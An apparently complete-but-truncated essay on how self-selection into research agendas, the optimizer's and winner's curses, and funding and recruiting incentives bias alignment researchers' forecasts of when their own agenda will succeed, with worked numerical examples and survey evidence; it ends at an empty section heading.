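# How selection and incentives bias researchers' estimates of when their own agenda will succeed

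## What is being estimated, and how the answer can be biased

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, pursue the goals their developers and users intend. A research agenda in this field is a line of work with a stated problem, a method and an idea of what would count as success. One agenda might try to read a model's goals from its internal computations, and another might try to prove guarantees about how an agent will behave. Suppose ten people who work on the same agenda answer a survey about how many years it will take to succeed. Nine answer 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 15 and 20, and the tenth answers "never". The median is eight years, halfway between 7 and 9.

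These ten researchers probably know the agenda better than anyone else, but their estimate of eight years may still be biased. All ten chose to work on the agenda, some may raise money or recruit for it, and all have colleagues whose respect they want. Each of these facts can shift the estimate, though not all in the same direction.

### Three questions behind one number

"When will it succeed?" is an ambiguous question. A respondent could be answering any of these:

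- When will the agenda reach its goal, if it ever does?
- Will it ever reach its goal?
- Will it reach its goal before very capable AI arrives?

If the surveyors discard the "never" in the survey as a non-answer, the median of the other nine answers is seven years. If they count it as later than any date, the median is eight. Either way, they don't learn how likely the nine think success is. Someone who writes "six years" may mean "six years if it works, and I'd give that one chance in five".

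Suppose one respondent answers all three questions. She gives the agenda a 40% chance of ever succeeding and, if it does succeed, a 50% chance of doing so within eight years, so her probability of success by year eight is 20%. If it succeeds, she also sees a 25% chance that it does so within four years and a 90% chance within twenty. Her probability that the agenda succeeds in time is therefore 10% if very capable AI arrives in four years, 20% if it arrives in eight, and 36% if it arrives in twenty. Her opinion of the agenda is the same in all three cases, and only the AI timeline (the expected date of very capable AI) differs.

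This arithmetic assumes that the agenda's pace doesn't depend on AI progress, which is questionable. A researcher who expects AI systems to do much of the research may bring her date forward when her AI timeline shortens. Another researcher may expect very capable AI within ten years and think that success after it arrives won't count. She can then only name dates within those ten years, so her "if it ever does" date will be early even if she thinks the agenda is nearly hopeless.

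Forecasts of whether the AI control problem will be solved in time have changed on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities for future events. The control problem covers alignment and other safeguards, such as restricting what an AI can do. Metaculus' April 2022 essay *AI safety and timelines* reports a 10% chance that someone solves it before the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. Forecasters then put the median date of the first AGI at 2037. By about September 2024, Metaculus showed a 1% chance that the control problem would be solved before "weak" AGI, which was forecast for April 2028.

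On a crude calculation, the shorter window accounts for most of that drop, assuming that the two wordings are comparable. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, 10% over fifteen years becomes about 2.5% over three and a half. The rest of the drop might reflect lost faith in the research or careless forecasting of an unlikely event. In an undated copy of Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, the median of 212 forecasters is 1% and the mean is 4.5%, so a minority is much more hopeful.

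### What could push the eight years up or down

An estimate is optimistic here if it gives an earlier date or a higher probability for success than another estimate or the eventual outcome does. A pessimistic estimate gives a later date or a lower probability.

Selection bias is error that arises when the people in a sample differ systematically from the people who could have been in it. Suppose forty competent researchers looked at the agenda when it was new, and their honest guesses had a median of twelve years. The researchers who liked the agenda best joined it and became insiders. The others remained outsiders, people with relevant knowledge who have never worked on it. A survey of insiders could then give a median of eight years even if no one exaggerated. Departures add to the effect because the survey also misses leavers (people who worked on the agenda and stopped), some of whom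 left because they had lost faith in it. How far selection moves the median depends on how noisy the early guesses were and how many agendas each person had to choose from.

Motivated reporting is stating an estimate that differs from one's belief because of the effect the statement will have. A team leader who expects success in twelve years may say eight to a funder who won't wait more than ten. She may also say fifteen if she expects someone to hold her to the date. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one participant in a 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers recalls being tempted to sound less worried. The participant was about to answer 65% where reputable colleagues might answer 10%, and worried about making the community look weird, but gave the true numbers anyway.

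Pessimism signaling is the opposite bias, in which people state a low chance or a late date to appear serious, rigorous or loyal to a group. An insider who privately expects success in five years might say eight because five sounds naive. If enough insiders did this, a survey's median would be too late. People who adjust their answers this way may also be wrong about what the group thinks. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) asked about 125 alignment researchers for their own views and for their guesses about everyone else's. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did.

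With motivated belief, the respondent sincerely holds the eight-year estimate, but what she wants or needs to be true has shifted it. The forum post *Motivated reasoning confirmation bias and AI risk theory* describes the process as largely unconscious and doesn't assume that it favours good news. People may want a bright future, or they may be attached to a theory or to an image of themselves as "willing to look doom in the face". For someone whose career depends on the agenda, though, early success is the more comfortable belief. An anonymous survey removes much of the incentive for motivated reporting, but it doesn't correct an estimate that the respondent already believes.

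The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when similar projects have run late. A researcher might add up the months for each step she has planned and arrive at eight years. Her date is too early because it leaves out the dead ends she can't yet foresee. This can happen without a funder or an audience, and even to someone who doubts that the agenda will work at all.

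Several of these biases can affect the same person, so an estimate of eight years could be right because a bias toward earlier dates happened to cancel one toward later dates.

### Pessimists about the problem, optimists about the agenda

Alignment researchers are selected for their beliefs at least twice. People who enter the field tend to think alignment is hard, since someone who expected it to be easy would have little reason to work on it. People who then join a particular agenda tend to think it is promising. The same ten respondents can therefore be more pessimistic than other AI researchers about alignment in general and more optimistic than other alignment researchers about their own approach.

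The survey by Berg and colleagues shows roughly this pattern at the level of the field. Respondents generally denied that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before AGI, and that current agendas cover the space of plausible approaches well. Yet they were enthusiastic about particular directions, above all interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations of what models can do. This doesn't prove selection, because a field can be behind schedule and still have some good ideas. The surveyors recruited almost all of the 125 respondents through a post on the forum LessWrong, so it is hard to say whom they represent.

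The agenda's stated goal determines which selection matters more for the eight-year answer. If the goal is a working method for detecting one kind of deception in models, respondents are mainly judging their own approach, so the optimism that led them to join it should matter most. If the goal is to solve alignment, their view of the whole problem also affects the answer, and the net direction of the bias is unclear. If the question is changed to "will it succeed before very capable AI?", any tendency of the field to attract people with short AI timelines also affects the answer.

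### Why disagreement is not yet bias

Suppose a second survey asks outsiders about the same agenda and gets an estimate of twenty years. Some of the twelve-year gap between the surveys may reflect the insiders' knowledge rather than their bias. Insiders have seen unpublished results, and they know which apparent obstacles they have already dealt with.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compares predictions of human-level AI and finds that the median researcher working specifically on AGI expected it about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. Selection could explain this gap, since people who are optimistic about AGI are probably more likely to work on it. AI Impacts notes that expertise, wishful thinking or the planning fallacy could also contribute, so it treats the gap as a rough upper bound on the selection effect. It also points out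 that sorting people into fields by optimism biases the average prediction only when one group supplies more than its share of the predictions. A survey of insiders is the extreme case, because one group supplies all of them.

Estimates from two samples can differ widely partly because the surveys asked different questions at different times. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk, given by Soares, on whether AI will cause human extinction. Before the talk, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 40–60%. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. Attendees had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title, which surely contributed to the gap. But they also had to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and they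 chose from ranges, whereas the AI researchers gave a number. AI had also advanced for more than two years between the surveys. Kestin and Soares list all of these differences, and add that career choice may have biased the AI researchers' estimates downwards.

How the two groups react to news doesn't show whether their wishes distort their beliefs. If an experiment fails and the insiders barely move while the skeptics (insiders or outsiders with a reputation for doubting the agenda) become more doubtful, the cause could be motivated belief or different starting beliefs. Little (2021) shows this in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. In his model, every person whose wishes distort her beliefs has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person with different starting beliefs and no such wishes who ends up with identical beliefs after any piece of evidence. An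 observer who sees only their beliefs can't tell the two apart.

If most teams rate their own agenda above average, they aren't necessarily biased. Benoît and Dubra (2011) prove in *Apparent Overconfidence* that rational people can produce this pattern. For example, if an early test eliminates one agenda in five, every team in the remaining four fifths can reasonably think its agenda is better than the average of the original set, because it passed the test.

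Three kinds of evidence do better:

- **Outcomes.** If agendas that insiders expected to finish in eight years keep taking fifteen, the insiders' estimates were too early, whatever the reason. Researchers have done this sort of check on investigators' forecasts for their own clinical trials. It takes years, and it requires a goal definite enough for people to agree on whether the agenda has reached it.
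- **Random assignment.** If a lottery decides who works on which agenda, prior enthusiasm can't explain why the groups later disagree. A lottery for careers is unrealistic, but experimenters can hand out small stakes at random, or design a task in which rational updating predicts no effect. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, took the latter course. He had news sources tell people that the true answer to a factual question lay above or below the median of their own beliefs. By their own lights both messages were equally likely, so a rational person learns nothing about which source to trust. Thaler found politically motivated reasoning on topics including immigration, crime and climate change. A purpose-built test can also answer the objection about above-average ratings: Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015), in *Does the Better‐Than‐Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident*, ran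 two quiz experiments and found people placing themselves too high even by the stricter standard.
- **A known sampling frame**, meaning a list of everyone whom the survey could have asked. With a list, surveyors can go back to the people who didn't reply. The survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) tried this, because of a worry that experts who thought human-level AI unlikely had ignored the questionnaire. The surveyors picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email. Three answered, and their dates gave no support to the worry, though three people can't rule it out.

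Researchers can use a sampling frame only to check whether the respondents represent their group. To check whether the group is right, they need outcomes and a way of scoring forecasts against them.

### Scoring a forecast

In a hypothetical group of ten agendas, each has a clear goal and a deadline eight years away. Three succeed by the deadline, so the base rate, the share of similar projects that succeed, is 30%.

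An outsider who knew the base rate from earlier agendas gave each of the ten agendas a 30% chance of success. One insider on each agenda forecast only that agenda. The insiders on the three agendas that later succeeded said 90%, and those on the seven that failed said 60%.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The outsider scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. The insiders score (3 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.255, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

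| Forecast | Three successes | Seven failures | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.210 |
| Insiders | 90% | 60% | 69% | 0.255 |
| Insiders, minus 40 points | 50% | 20% | 29% | 0.103 |

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The outsider is perfectly calibrated, having given every agenda a 30% chance when 30% of them succeeded, while the insiders' forecasts are on average 39 points too high. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate the successes from the failures, regardless of how high the forecasts are on average. The insiders' forecasts discriminate perfectly, while the outsider's don't discriminate at all because they are the same for every agenda.

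Subtracting 40 points from every insider forecast more than halves the insiders' Brier score and makes their forecasts much more accurate than the outsider's. So badly inflated estimates can still be the most useful ones available if someone knows roughly how much to subtract. In the example, the 40-point correction comes from ten finished agendas. The funder with the eight-year median has one unfinished agenda, so it has to estimate the correction from what is known about how the ten researchers came to work on it.

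## How choosing an agenda selects for optimistic estimates

The ten researchers with the eight-year median all chose their agenda over others they could have worked on. That choice can make their estimates look optimistic to everyone else, even if all ten are honest and reason well.

Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, derives this from a simple model. Several people have different priors, meaning that they start from different probabilities before seeing any evidence. Each person chooses, from several possible actions, the one she thinks is most likely to succeed.

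An observer with her own priors will, on average, rate the chosen action about as highly as any other, and so lower than the chooser does. The chooser picked it because it scored well on the chooser's priors, which is no evidence of how it scores on the observer's. Everyone therefore looks overoptimistic to everyone else, even though each person has chosen correctly given their own beliefs.

Suppose there are N agendas, each person's estimate of each agenda's chance of success is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and each person chooses the agenda they rate highest. The probability that all N draws fall below some value x is x^N, so the highest draw averages the integral of 1 − x^N from 0 to 1, which is N/(N + 1). With four agendas, people rate the agenda they chose at 0.8 on average. An outsider picked without regard to her own preferences rates the same agenda at 0.5 on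 average.

Someone who works on one of the other three agendas tends to rate this one lower. Her four ratings add up to 2 on average, and her own agenda accounts for 0.8 of that, which leaves (2 − 0.8)/3 = 0.4 for each of the others. So the same selection that makes insiders look too positive can make researchers on rival agendas look unfairly negative.

The gap widens with more agendas to choose from and with more disagreement about them, as Santos-Pinto and Sobel (2005) note in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments*. With nine agendas, the chosen one gets a rating of 0.9. If everyone's ratings lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the favourite of four gets only 0.56. Alignment researchers have many agendas and disagree a lot about which are good, so the effect should be large if the model applies to them.

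The 0.8 and the 0.5 are both opinions, so the gap between them doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

### Failure, luck and private standards

Van den Steen also shows that people in this position tend to credit their successes to their own choice and blame their failures on outside factors. Suppose, for example, that a sound agenda misses its deadline one time in five through bad luck, and an unsound agenda always misses. An insider initially gives the agenda an 80% chance of being sound, and an outsider gives it 50%. If the agenda misses its deadline, then by Bayes' rule the insider should put the chance that it was sound but unlucky at 44%, and the outsider should put it at 17%. The outsider may think the insider is making excuses, but both have applied the same rule to the same evidence, and they disagree only because their initial estimates differed.

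In an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (2002), Van den Steen shows that these biases can still hinder the insider's learning, and that two collaborators' estimates of their own contributions often add up to more than 100%.

Santos-Pinto and Sobel extend the idea from choosing a project to getting good at it. In their model, people disagree about which skills make up an ability, invest in the skills they think matter, and then judge themselves and others by that standard. In one of their examples, a driver who thinks parking matters practises parking and ends up rating herself above an equally talented driver who practised on freeways. Similarly, an alignment researcher who believes that reading a model's internal computations is most of the alignment problem could choose to work on that, and then see each advance as a large share of the remaining work. Someone who thinks it is a tenth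 of the problem would barely change her estimate of when alignment will be solved after the same advance.

Both models need people to choose, so assigning researchers to agendas at random would remove this source of optimism.

### A worked example in years

The same selection affects estimates of dates. In this invented example, an agenda will take 20 years, and many people estimate its length when it is new. Their estimates are lognormal, meaning that the logarithms follow a bell curve, which suits guesses that are as likely to be half the true value as double it. The median estimate is 20 years and the standard deviation is 0.7 on the log scale, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 10 and 40 years. Anyone whose estimate is under 10 years joins.

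On a log scale, the 10-year cutoff is 0.99 standard deviations below the centre of 20 years (ln(10/20)/0.7 = −0.99), and about 16% of a bell curve lies below that point. That 16% averages 1.52 standard deviations below the centre, which converts back to 20 × e^(−1.52 × 0.7), or roughly 7 years. This is a geometric mean, which averages values on the log scale, so 10 and 40 average to 20.

| Group | Share of those who looked | Geometric mean of estimates |
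|---|---|---|
| Joined (under 10 years) | 16% | 7 years |
| Did not join (10 years or more) | 84% | 24.5 years |
| Vocal skeptics (over 40 years) | 16% | 58 years |
| Everyone | 100% | 20 years |

An agenda's vocal skeptics are among those who did not join it. They expect it to succeed so late that they might bother to write a critique.

A larger survey of insiders wouldn't help, since every insider's estimate is under 10 years and the true figure is 20. A panel with equal numbers of insiders and outsiders has a geometric mean of about 13 years, because insiders get half the weight but were only 16% of the people who considered the agenda. Weighting each group by its real size brings the mean back to 20 years.

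Asking only the vocal skeptics produces an error about as large as asking only the insiders, but in the opposite direction. Averaging the two groups gives 20 years here only because the cutoffs are half and double the true value. If skeptics spoke up only when their estimates were over 60 years, their mean would be 81 years and the combined answer would be 24.

The 17-year gap between insiders and outsiders comes from invented numbers, so its closeness to the gap that AI Impacts found is a coincidence.

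### Changing the assumptions

Weighting by group size worked because the people who looked at the agenda were right on average. Keep the 10-year cutoff and the same spread, but let the average opinion vary:

| Everyone's geometric mean | Share who join | Insiders' mean | Outsiders' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 5.7 years | 17.5 years |
| 20 years | 16% | 6.9 years | 24.5 years |
| 40 years | 2% | 7.7 years | 41.6 years |

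The average estimate quadruples from top to bottom, while the insiders' estimate moves by two years. Insiders' estimates mostly reflect how early people had to expect success before they would join. The share of people who considered the agenda and turned it down is much more informative, but hardly anyone records it.

Average opinion about an agenda may be wrong, even when it is measured perfectly. If the mean estimate across everyone is 20 years, but insiders say 7 and are right, weighting their answers against everyone else's makes the estimate worse. This could happen with an unfamiliar idea that most people misjudge in the same way.

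Errors may also be correlated, perhaps because everyone formed their view from the same influential paper. In the extreme case, they all hold the same estimate, so either everyone wants to join or nobody does. If that shared estimate comes from the same bell curve as before, everyone will want to join 16% of the agendas that really take 20 years, and the typical estimate for those agendas is again 7 years. People who stayed out for unrelated reasons would give the same estimate, so comparing insiders with outsiders no longer reveals the bias, even though it is as large as before.

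People also join agendas for reasons other than an early date. They may want to work with a particular mentor, or think the agenda is an important long shot that nobody else will try. Suppose these other attractions vary as much as the dates do, count equally in the decision and are unrelated to the dates. If the keenest 16% join, their mean estimate is 9.4 years instead of 7. A community that tells newcomers to look for neglected long shots should therefore select less strongly for early dates than one that tells them to back whatever seems most likely to work.

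Finally, insiders learn from the work after they join. Suppose each insider gets new evidence whose errors are unrelated to those in her first guess. If the evidence is as reliable as the guess and she weights them equally, the insiders' mean rises from 7 years to about 12. If the evidence is four times as reliable (a quarter of the variance), the mean rises to about 16. That is as close to the truth, as a ratio, as the outsiders' 24.5, and the insiders' individual estimates vary only about half as much as the outsiders' do. So a funder might reasonably discount the estimates of people who joined last month much more heavily than those of people who have worked on the agenda for years, unless the people who found discouraging evidence have already left.

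### The optimizer's curse and how much to shrink

The joiners in the example take their first estimates at face value, which may be realistic. In the four studies of *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers behaved as if they didn't know that people tend to choose what they have overestimated. But someone who knows about this tendency can correct their estimates for it.

Decision analysts call the problem the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a single decision maker who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated.

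The wiki page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest illustration, in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker can expect to be disappointed by that amount. With thirty options, the highest estimate averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser 2011). If time estimates have the log standard deviation of 0.7 used above, a researcher who compares three agendas that will each take 20 years will typically estimate 11 years for the one that looks quickest. With thirty agendas, that estimate falls to about 5 years.

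The curse weakens when some options really are better than others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. In the new results, when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and her expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22). When they are two apart, she picks the best option 92% of the time, and her expected disappointment is still 0.21. So a researcher can be right that her agenda is the best one available and still be too optimistic about it.

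The remedy is to treat the estimate as a noisy measurement and pull it toward what is typical for such projects. For dates, the base rate is the typical time that similar agendas have taken, and the calculation goes on the log scale:

log(corrected estimate) = w × log(own estimate) + (1 − w) × log(base-rate time)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

τ is the standard deviation of the true (log) times across agendas, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in a person's estimate. The weight w, called the shrinkage factor, is close to 1 when the true times differ a lot and people can estimate them well, and close to 0 when the true times are similar and the estimates are mostly noise.

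If an insider estimates 7 years, the base rate is 20 years, and σ and τ are both 0.7, then w is 0.5 and her corrected estimate is about 12 years. If τ is 0.35 instead, w falls to 0.2 and the corrected estimate rises to about 16 years. In the worked example, the agenda took exactly 20 years. Someone who knew that all such agendas take 20 years would set w to zero and ignore her own impression.

Suppose true times vary around 20 years with τ = 0.7, and people join any agenda they think will take under 10 years. Their unshrunk estimates average 5.6 years, but the agendas they join actually take an average of 10.6. Moving each estimate halfway to 20 on the log scale raises their average to 10.6, which removes the bias.

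It does so only if τ and the base rate are about right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that some of the curse remains when the assumed spread of true values is too wide. In the example above, an insider who assumes that τ is 0.7 when it is really 0.35 will raise her estimate only to 12 years, when it should be 16. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical model, which treats the base rate and the spread as unknown too and estimates them from the whole set of options. So few alignment agendas have finished that whoever applies the formula has to guess τ and the base rate, or borrow them from other kinds of research. The answer depends heavily on both.

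A researcher may also doubt that the formula applies to her. Smith and Winkler's decision maker treats her estimates as measurements that contain error. The people in Van den Steen's model know that others disagree with them, but they don't regard their own priors as noise, so they see nothing to correct. A researcher who thinks she happened to get a favourable impression of an agenda has a reason to shrink her estimate, but if she thinks she understands why it will work and others don't, shrinking it will feel like throwing away what she knows, and the formula can't be used to determine which view is right.

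### What the people who declined know

Shrinkage corrects for the noise in a person's own estimate, but it doesn't use the fact that other people looked at the agenda and decided not to pursue it. Bidders at an auction face the same problem when the item is worth the same to all of them and each can only estimate its value. *Bayesian Estimation in Common-Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, a programming tutorial, first applies the shrinkage formula to a bidder's own estimate and treats the result as the naive bid. It then subtracts a further amount because winning means that everyone else's estimate was lower.

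The further adjustment can matter a lot for a research agenda. Suppose everyone shrinks their estimate correctly, with w = 0.5 and a base rate of 20 years, and joins if the corrected estimate is under 10 years. Only people whose original estimate is under 5 years will join. If the agenda really takes 20 years, about 2% of people will have an estimate that low, and their corrected estimates will average 8.8 years. Each of them has used their own information properly, and their estimates would be right on average across all the agendas that such people join. But their estimates for this agenda are far too low, and the evidence for that is that 98% of the people who considered it didn't join.

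A funder can sometimes see this selection effect when the insiders can't. It might know how many researchers considered the agenda at a workshop, or how many turned down an offer to work on it. It would also need to know roughly why people stayed away, because not all of them thought the agenda would fail.

### Newcomers see only the agendas that someone pursued

A newcomer who wants a base rate has to get it from earlier agendas, and most of the ones she can find are agendas somebody chose to pursue. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, analyzes what happens when people learn from such a record.

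In his model, an investor gets an impression of a project but doesn't know how well such impressions predict returns. He therefore looks up past projects that give him the same impression, and invests if their average return exceeded the cost. Because nobody records the projects that others rejected, every project in his sample also impressed someone else enough to go ahead. His own project has only his impression in its favour, so the sample makes it look better than it is.

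Jehiel's example is about opening a business, but it also applies to research. Suppose half of all possible agendas are sound. A sound agenda looks Good to half the people who consider it and Medium to the other half. An unsound one looks Medium to half and Bad to the other half. People notice different features, so their impressions of the same agenda are independent. An agenda that looks Medium has a 50% chance of being sound, which we can suppose is too low to justify devoting a career to it.

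If earlier researchers understood all this, they pursued only agendas that looked Good to them, all of which were sound. Half of those agendas look Medium to a newcomer. Since these were all sound, she concludes that any agenda that looks Medium to her is sound, and joins one.

The record may be less misleading if earlier researchers learned as naively as the newcomer does. Suppose that out of 100 sound and 100 unsound agendas, they pursued every one that looked Good or Medium, which was all 100 sound ones and 50 unsound ones. Of these, 50 sound and 25 unsound agendas look Medium to the newcomer. She now gives a Medium-looking agenda a two-thirds chance, which is still too high but much better than certainty.

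So careful predecessors make the problem worse for people who learn naively from their record. Jehiel proves more generally that the larger the share of rational investors, the more the others overinvest. For alignment, this would mean that a field whose founders chose their agendas well could mislead newcomers more than one that had publicly tried many bad ideas.

The result depends on people forming different impressions of the same project. If everyone formed the same impression, the newcomer's sample wouldn't be distorted, because her predecessors would have accepted either all the projects that look like hers or none of them. The result also depends on better impressions being a sign of better projects across the whole range of impressions. Jehiel gives an example where this condition fails and people invest too little. In a version with normally distributed noise, the excess optimism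 is largest for middling impressions and fades for very good and very bad ones, where the impression alone is nearly enough to judge the project.

Jehiel notes that his model has an advantage over simply assuming different priors, because it predicts when the optimism should be large. Some indirect evidence for the model comes from Lerner and Malmendier (2013), which he cites. They found that business students with more former entrepreneurs among their classmates were less likely to start a company after graduating. Jehiel suggests that these classmates brought a less selected set of cases, including failures. Other explanations are possible, for instance that former entrepreneurs are good at talking people out of weak ideas.

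Jehiel's investors know the return on every past project. Alignment newcomers mostly lack this information because few agendas have clearly succeeded or failed. A newcomer often has to judge agendas by reputation, much of which comes from the people who chose them. If failed agendas also drop out of sight, she will be more optimistic still. Selection can also make people too pessimistic. Jehiel mentions research on schooling in poor neighbourhoods, where successful children tend to move away and the people who remain underestimate the value of education. Similarly, if AI companies absorb a successful alignment method into ordinary engineering and people stop thinking of it as alignment research, newcomers will mostly see the agendas that are still stuck, and may expect their own to take longer than they will.

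## Incentives to report early or late success

A researcher thinks her agenda is as likely to succeed within twelve years as later, with the same uncertainty as in the earlier examples (a standard deviation of 0.7 on the log scale). When a funder asks her for a date, she has to reduce a wide range of possible times to one number, and her choice will depend on whether an estimate that is too early or too late would be worse for her.

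Suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance of success within 12 years. If a year too early and a year too late are equally bad for her, she should say 12 years. If each year of lateness is three times as bad for her as each year of unnecessary caution, she should name a date she has a 75% chance of meeting, about 19 years away. If unnecessary caution is three times as bad as lateness, she should name a date she has only a 25% chance of meeting, about 7.5 years away. Her belief is the same in all three cases. She may not feel dishonest, because success by any of these dates is quite possible. Asking for the date by which she sees a 50% chance of success gives her less room to choose, though she can still skew her answer.

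Researchers who fear being held to a date give later estimates. That fear is probably weak for an agenda's final goal, because by the time anyone can check a twelve-year forecast, the funder's staff may have changed and the researcher may work elsewhere. The reward for an early date comes as soon as the funding arrives. Researchers therefore seem more likely to be cautious about next year's milestone and bold about the final goal than the reverse.

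### Winning a funding contest

Teams that compete for a funder who prefers quick results have a reason to predict success earlier than they expect it. But even if every team gave a sincere estimate, the winning team's date would tend to be too early.

Jørgensen's *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates* explains how the winner's curse, the auction problem from the previous section, arises when companies bid to write software and a client selects the winner. The most optimistic companies tend to make the lowest bids, and clients tend to choose a low bid. The effect is stronger when there are many bidders or the cost is very uncertain.

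A funder who favors early dates adds a second selection effect to the researchers' own choice of agenda. In the earlier example of an agenda that takes 20 years, the people who joined estimated about 7 years. If five of them apply separately for the same grant and the funder picks the earliest date, the winning estimate will typically be about 5 years.

Jørgensen and his colleague Grimstad simulated bidding rounds in which every company aimed for a 25% profit. With only five competent bidders, the winner made a substantial loss in several realistic scenarios. Jørgensen also describes a field study that invited 35 companies to bid a fixed price for the same project and then paid four of them to build it:

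| How the client chose the company | Cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Mainly on price (one company), or on price and competence (two companies) | 130–174% |
| Mainly on competence (one company) | 15% |

Four companies are too few to measure the size of the effect reliably. The company with the realistic estimate, which overran by 15%, had also asked for more than seven times the price of the cheapest. Still, the bids as a whole suggest that a low estimate can reflect ignorance. Companies with relevant experience bid 60% more on average than those without it, and companies that had helped to specify the project early on bid 70% more than those that joined later.

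In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, Jørgensen (2013) tested whether selecting low estimates leads to overruns, with software professionals who estimated a set of tasks and then completed them. Such selection could account for much of the overrun, and few software providers were aware of the effect. *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013) makes a similar argument about investment projects. A funder whose grantees all run late therefore can't conclude from this alone that they exaggerated.

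Clients can also make the estimates themselves worse. Jørgensen reports that companies gave over-optimistic estimates when they knew that the client had an unrealistically low budget, and that hints of future work can encourage wishful thinking. Companies also estimated the same task much more optimistically when the client called it a "minor extension" rather than new functionality. By analogy, a funder that says it wants alignment methods within five years may receive many five-year plans, including some from researchers who believe them.

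Jørgensen advises clients to choose two or three companies on competence alone before asking for bids. A research funder could shortlist teams the same way before asking for dates, but it would need some way to judge competence, and few alignment teams have finished an agenda. The software evidence also concerns the cost of projects that can be finished. A research agenda may never succeed, so competing for funding could lead teams to overstate its probability of success as well as give an earlier date.

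### Recruiting, and selling urgency

A newcomer wants to join a research agenda that will succeed and that she can contribute to. If insiders predict success in two years, the work may be finished before she is trained. If they predict it in forty years, she may look for a more promising agenda. Recruiters therefore have a reason to move very early estimates later and very late ones earlier. They can also make an estimate conditional on hiring, as in "ten years if we can hire thirty more people".

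One writer appealed for more alignment researchers, without promoting a particular agenda, when about 150 people worked full time on technical AI safety. The writer argued that slow progress was no reason for despair with so few people, and that a new researcher might be only a year away from the crucial insight. A critic replied that adding people often doesn't speed up work on a hard problem, and that many of those best placed to make progress were busy dealing with newcomers. If the critic is right, a predicted success date that depends on hiring could be too early even if the hiring goes to plan.

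A funder who favors urgent problems creates a different incentive. The money would seem unnecessary if the problem looked easy and wasted if it looked hopeless, so the strongest proposal combines a hard problem with a milestone that the team can reach during the grant. An applicant might say that alignment is decades away but that her team can build a useful deception detector in three years. She has a reason to overstate the first estimate and understate the second.

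### What researchers write in grant proposals

Research on science funding gives some evidence that applicants oversell their work, but it doesn't cover predicted dates of success. For years, British and Australian academics had to write statements for funders explaining how their research would benefit society. *Impact sensationalism* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) discusses exaggeration in these statements, following the pair's interview study, *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*. *Epistemic corruption and the research impact agenda* (Chubb, 2021), also based on interviews with academics in both countries, concludes that the early impact system encouraged epistemic vices, meaning bad habits of belief and inquiry. Such interviews can show that academics feel pressure to exaggerate and how they justify it to themselves, but not how large the exaggerations are or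 whether the academics who exaggerated won more money.

In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied which grant proposals won funding. Their sample included 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, 2,649 to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 561 to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The NIH and NSF proposals all came from a single university. The researchers counted how often any of 139 promotional words appeared in each proposal. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a one-percentage-point increase in the share of promotional words was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding, after controlling for factors such as the applicant's publications and earlier grants.

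One percentage point is a big difference, though, because promotional words make up only about 1% of a typical proposal. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a related analysis of biomedical proposals to two of the same funders, found similar odds ratios of 1.47 for the Novo Nordisk Foundation and 1.51 for the NIH. But the raw averages were 1.02% for successful Novo Nordisk proposals and 0.98% for unsuccessful ones, a difference of about one word in a proposal of average length.

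The association may not be causal, since people with better ideas may describe them more enthusiastically. Peng and colleagues found that proposals with more promotional words also cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, and that the resulting papers appeared in more highly cited journals. When the researchers replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms, a language model rated most proposals as less positive, but no grant reviewers took part.

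The word list includes words that make a solution sound good, such as "promising", "powerful" and "transformative", and words that make a problem sound bad, such as "alarming", "daunting" and "dire". A proposal can score highly by using either kind. Qiu and colleagues also found that the youngest applicants used about 50% more promotional words than the oldest, and that people asking for the most money used more than people asking for the least. Applicants with more to gain may promote their work harder, but younger researchers may simply have learned a different style.

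None of these researchers compared the dates in a proposal with the applicant's private estimate or the outcome. An applicant could call her method revolutionary and still give an honest date for finishing it.

### Looking well informed

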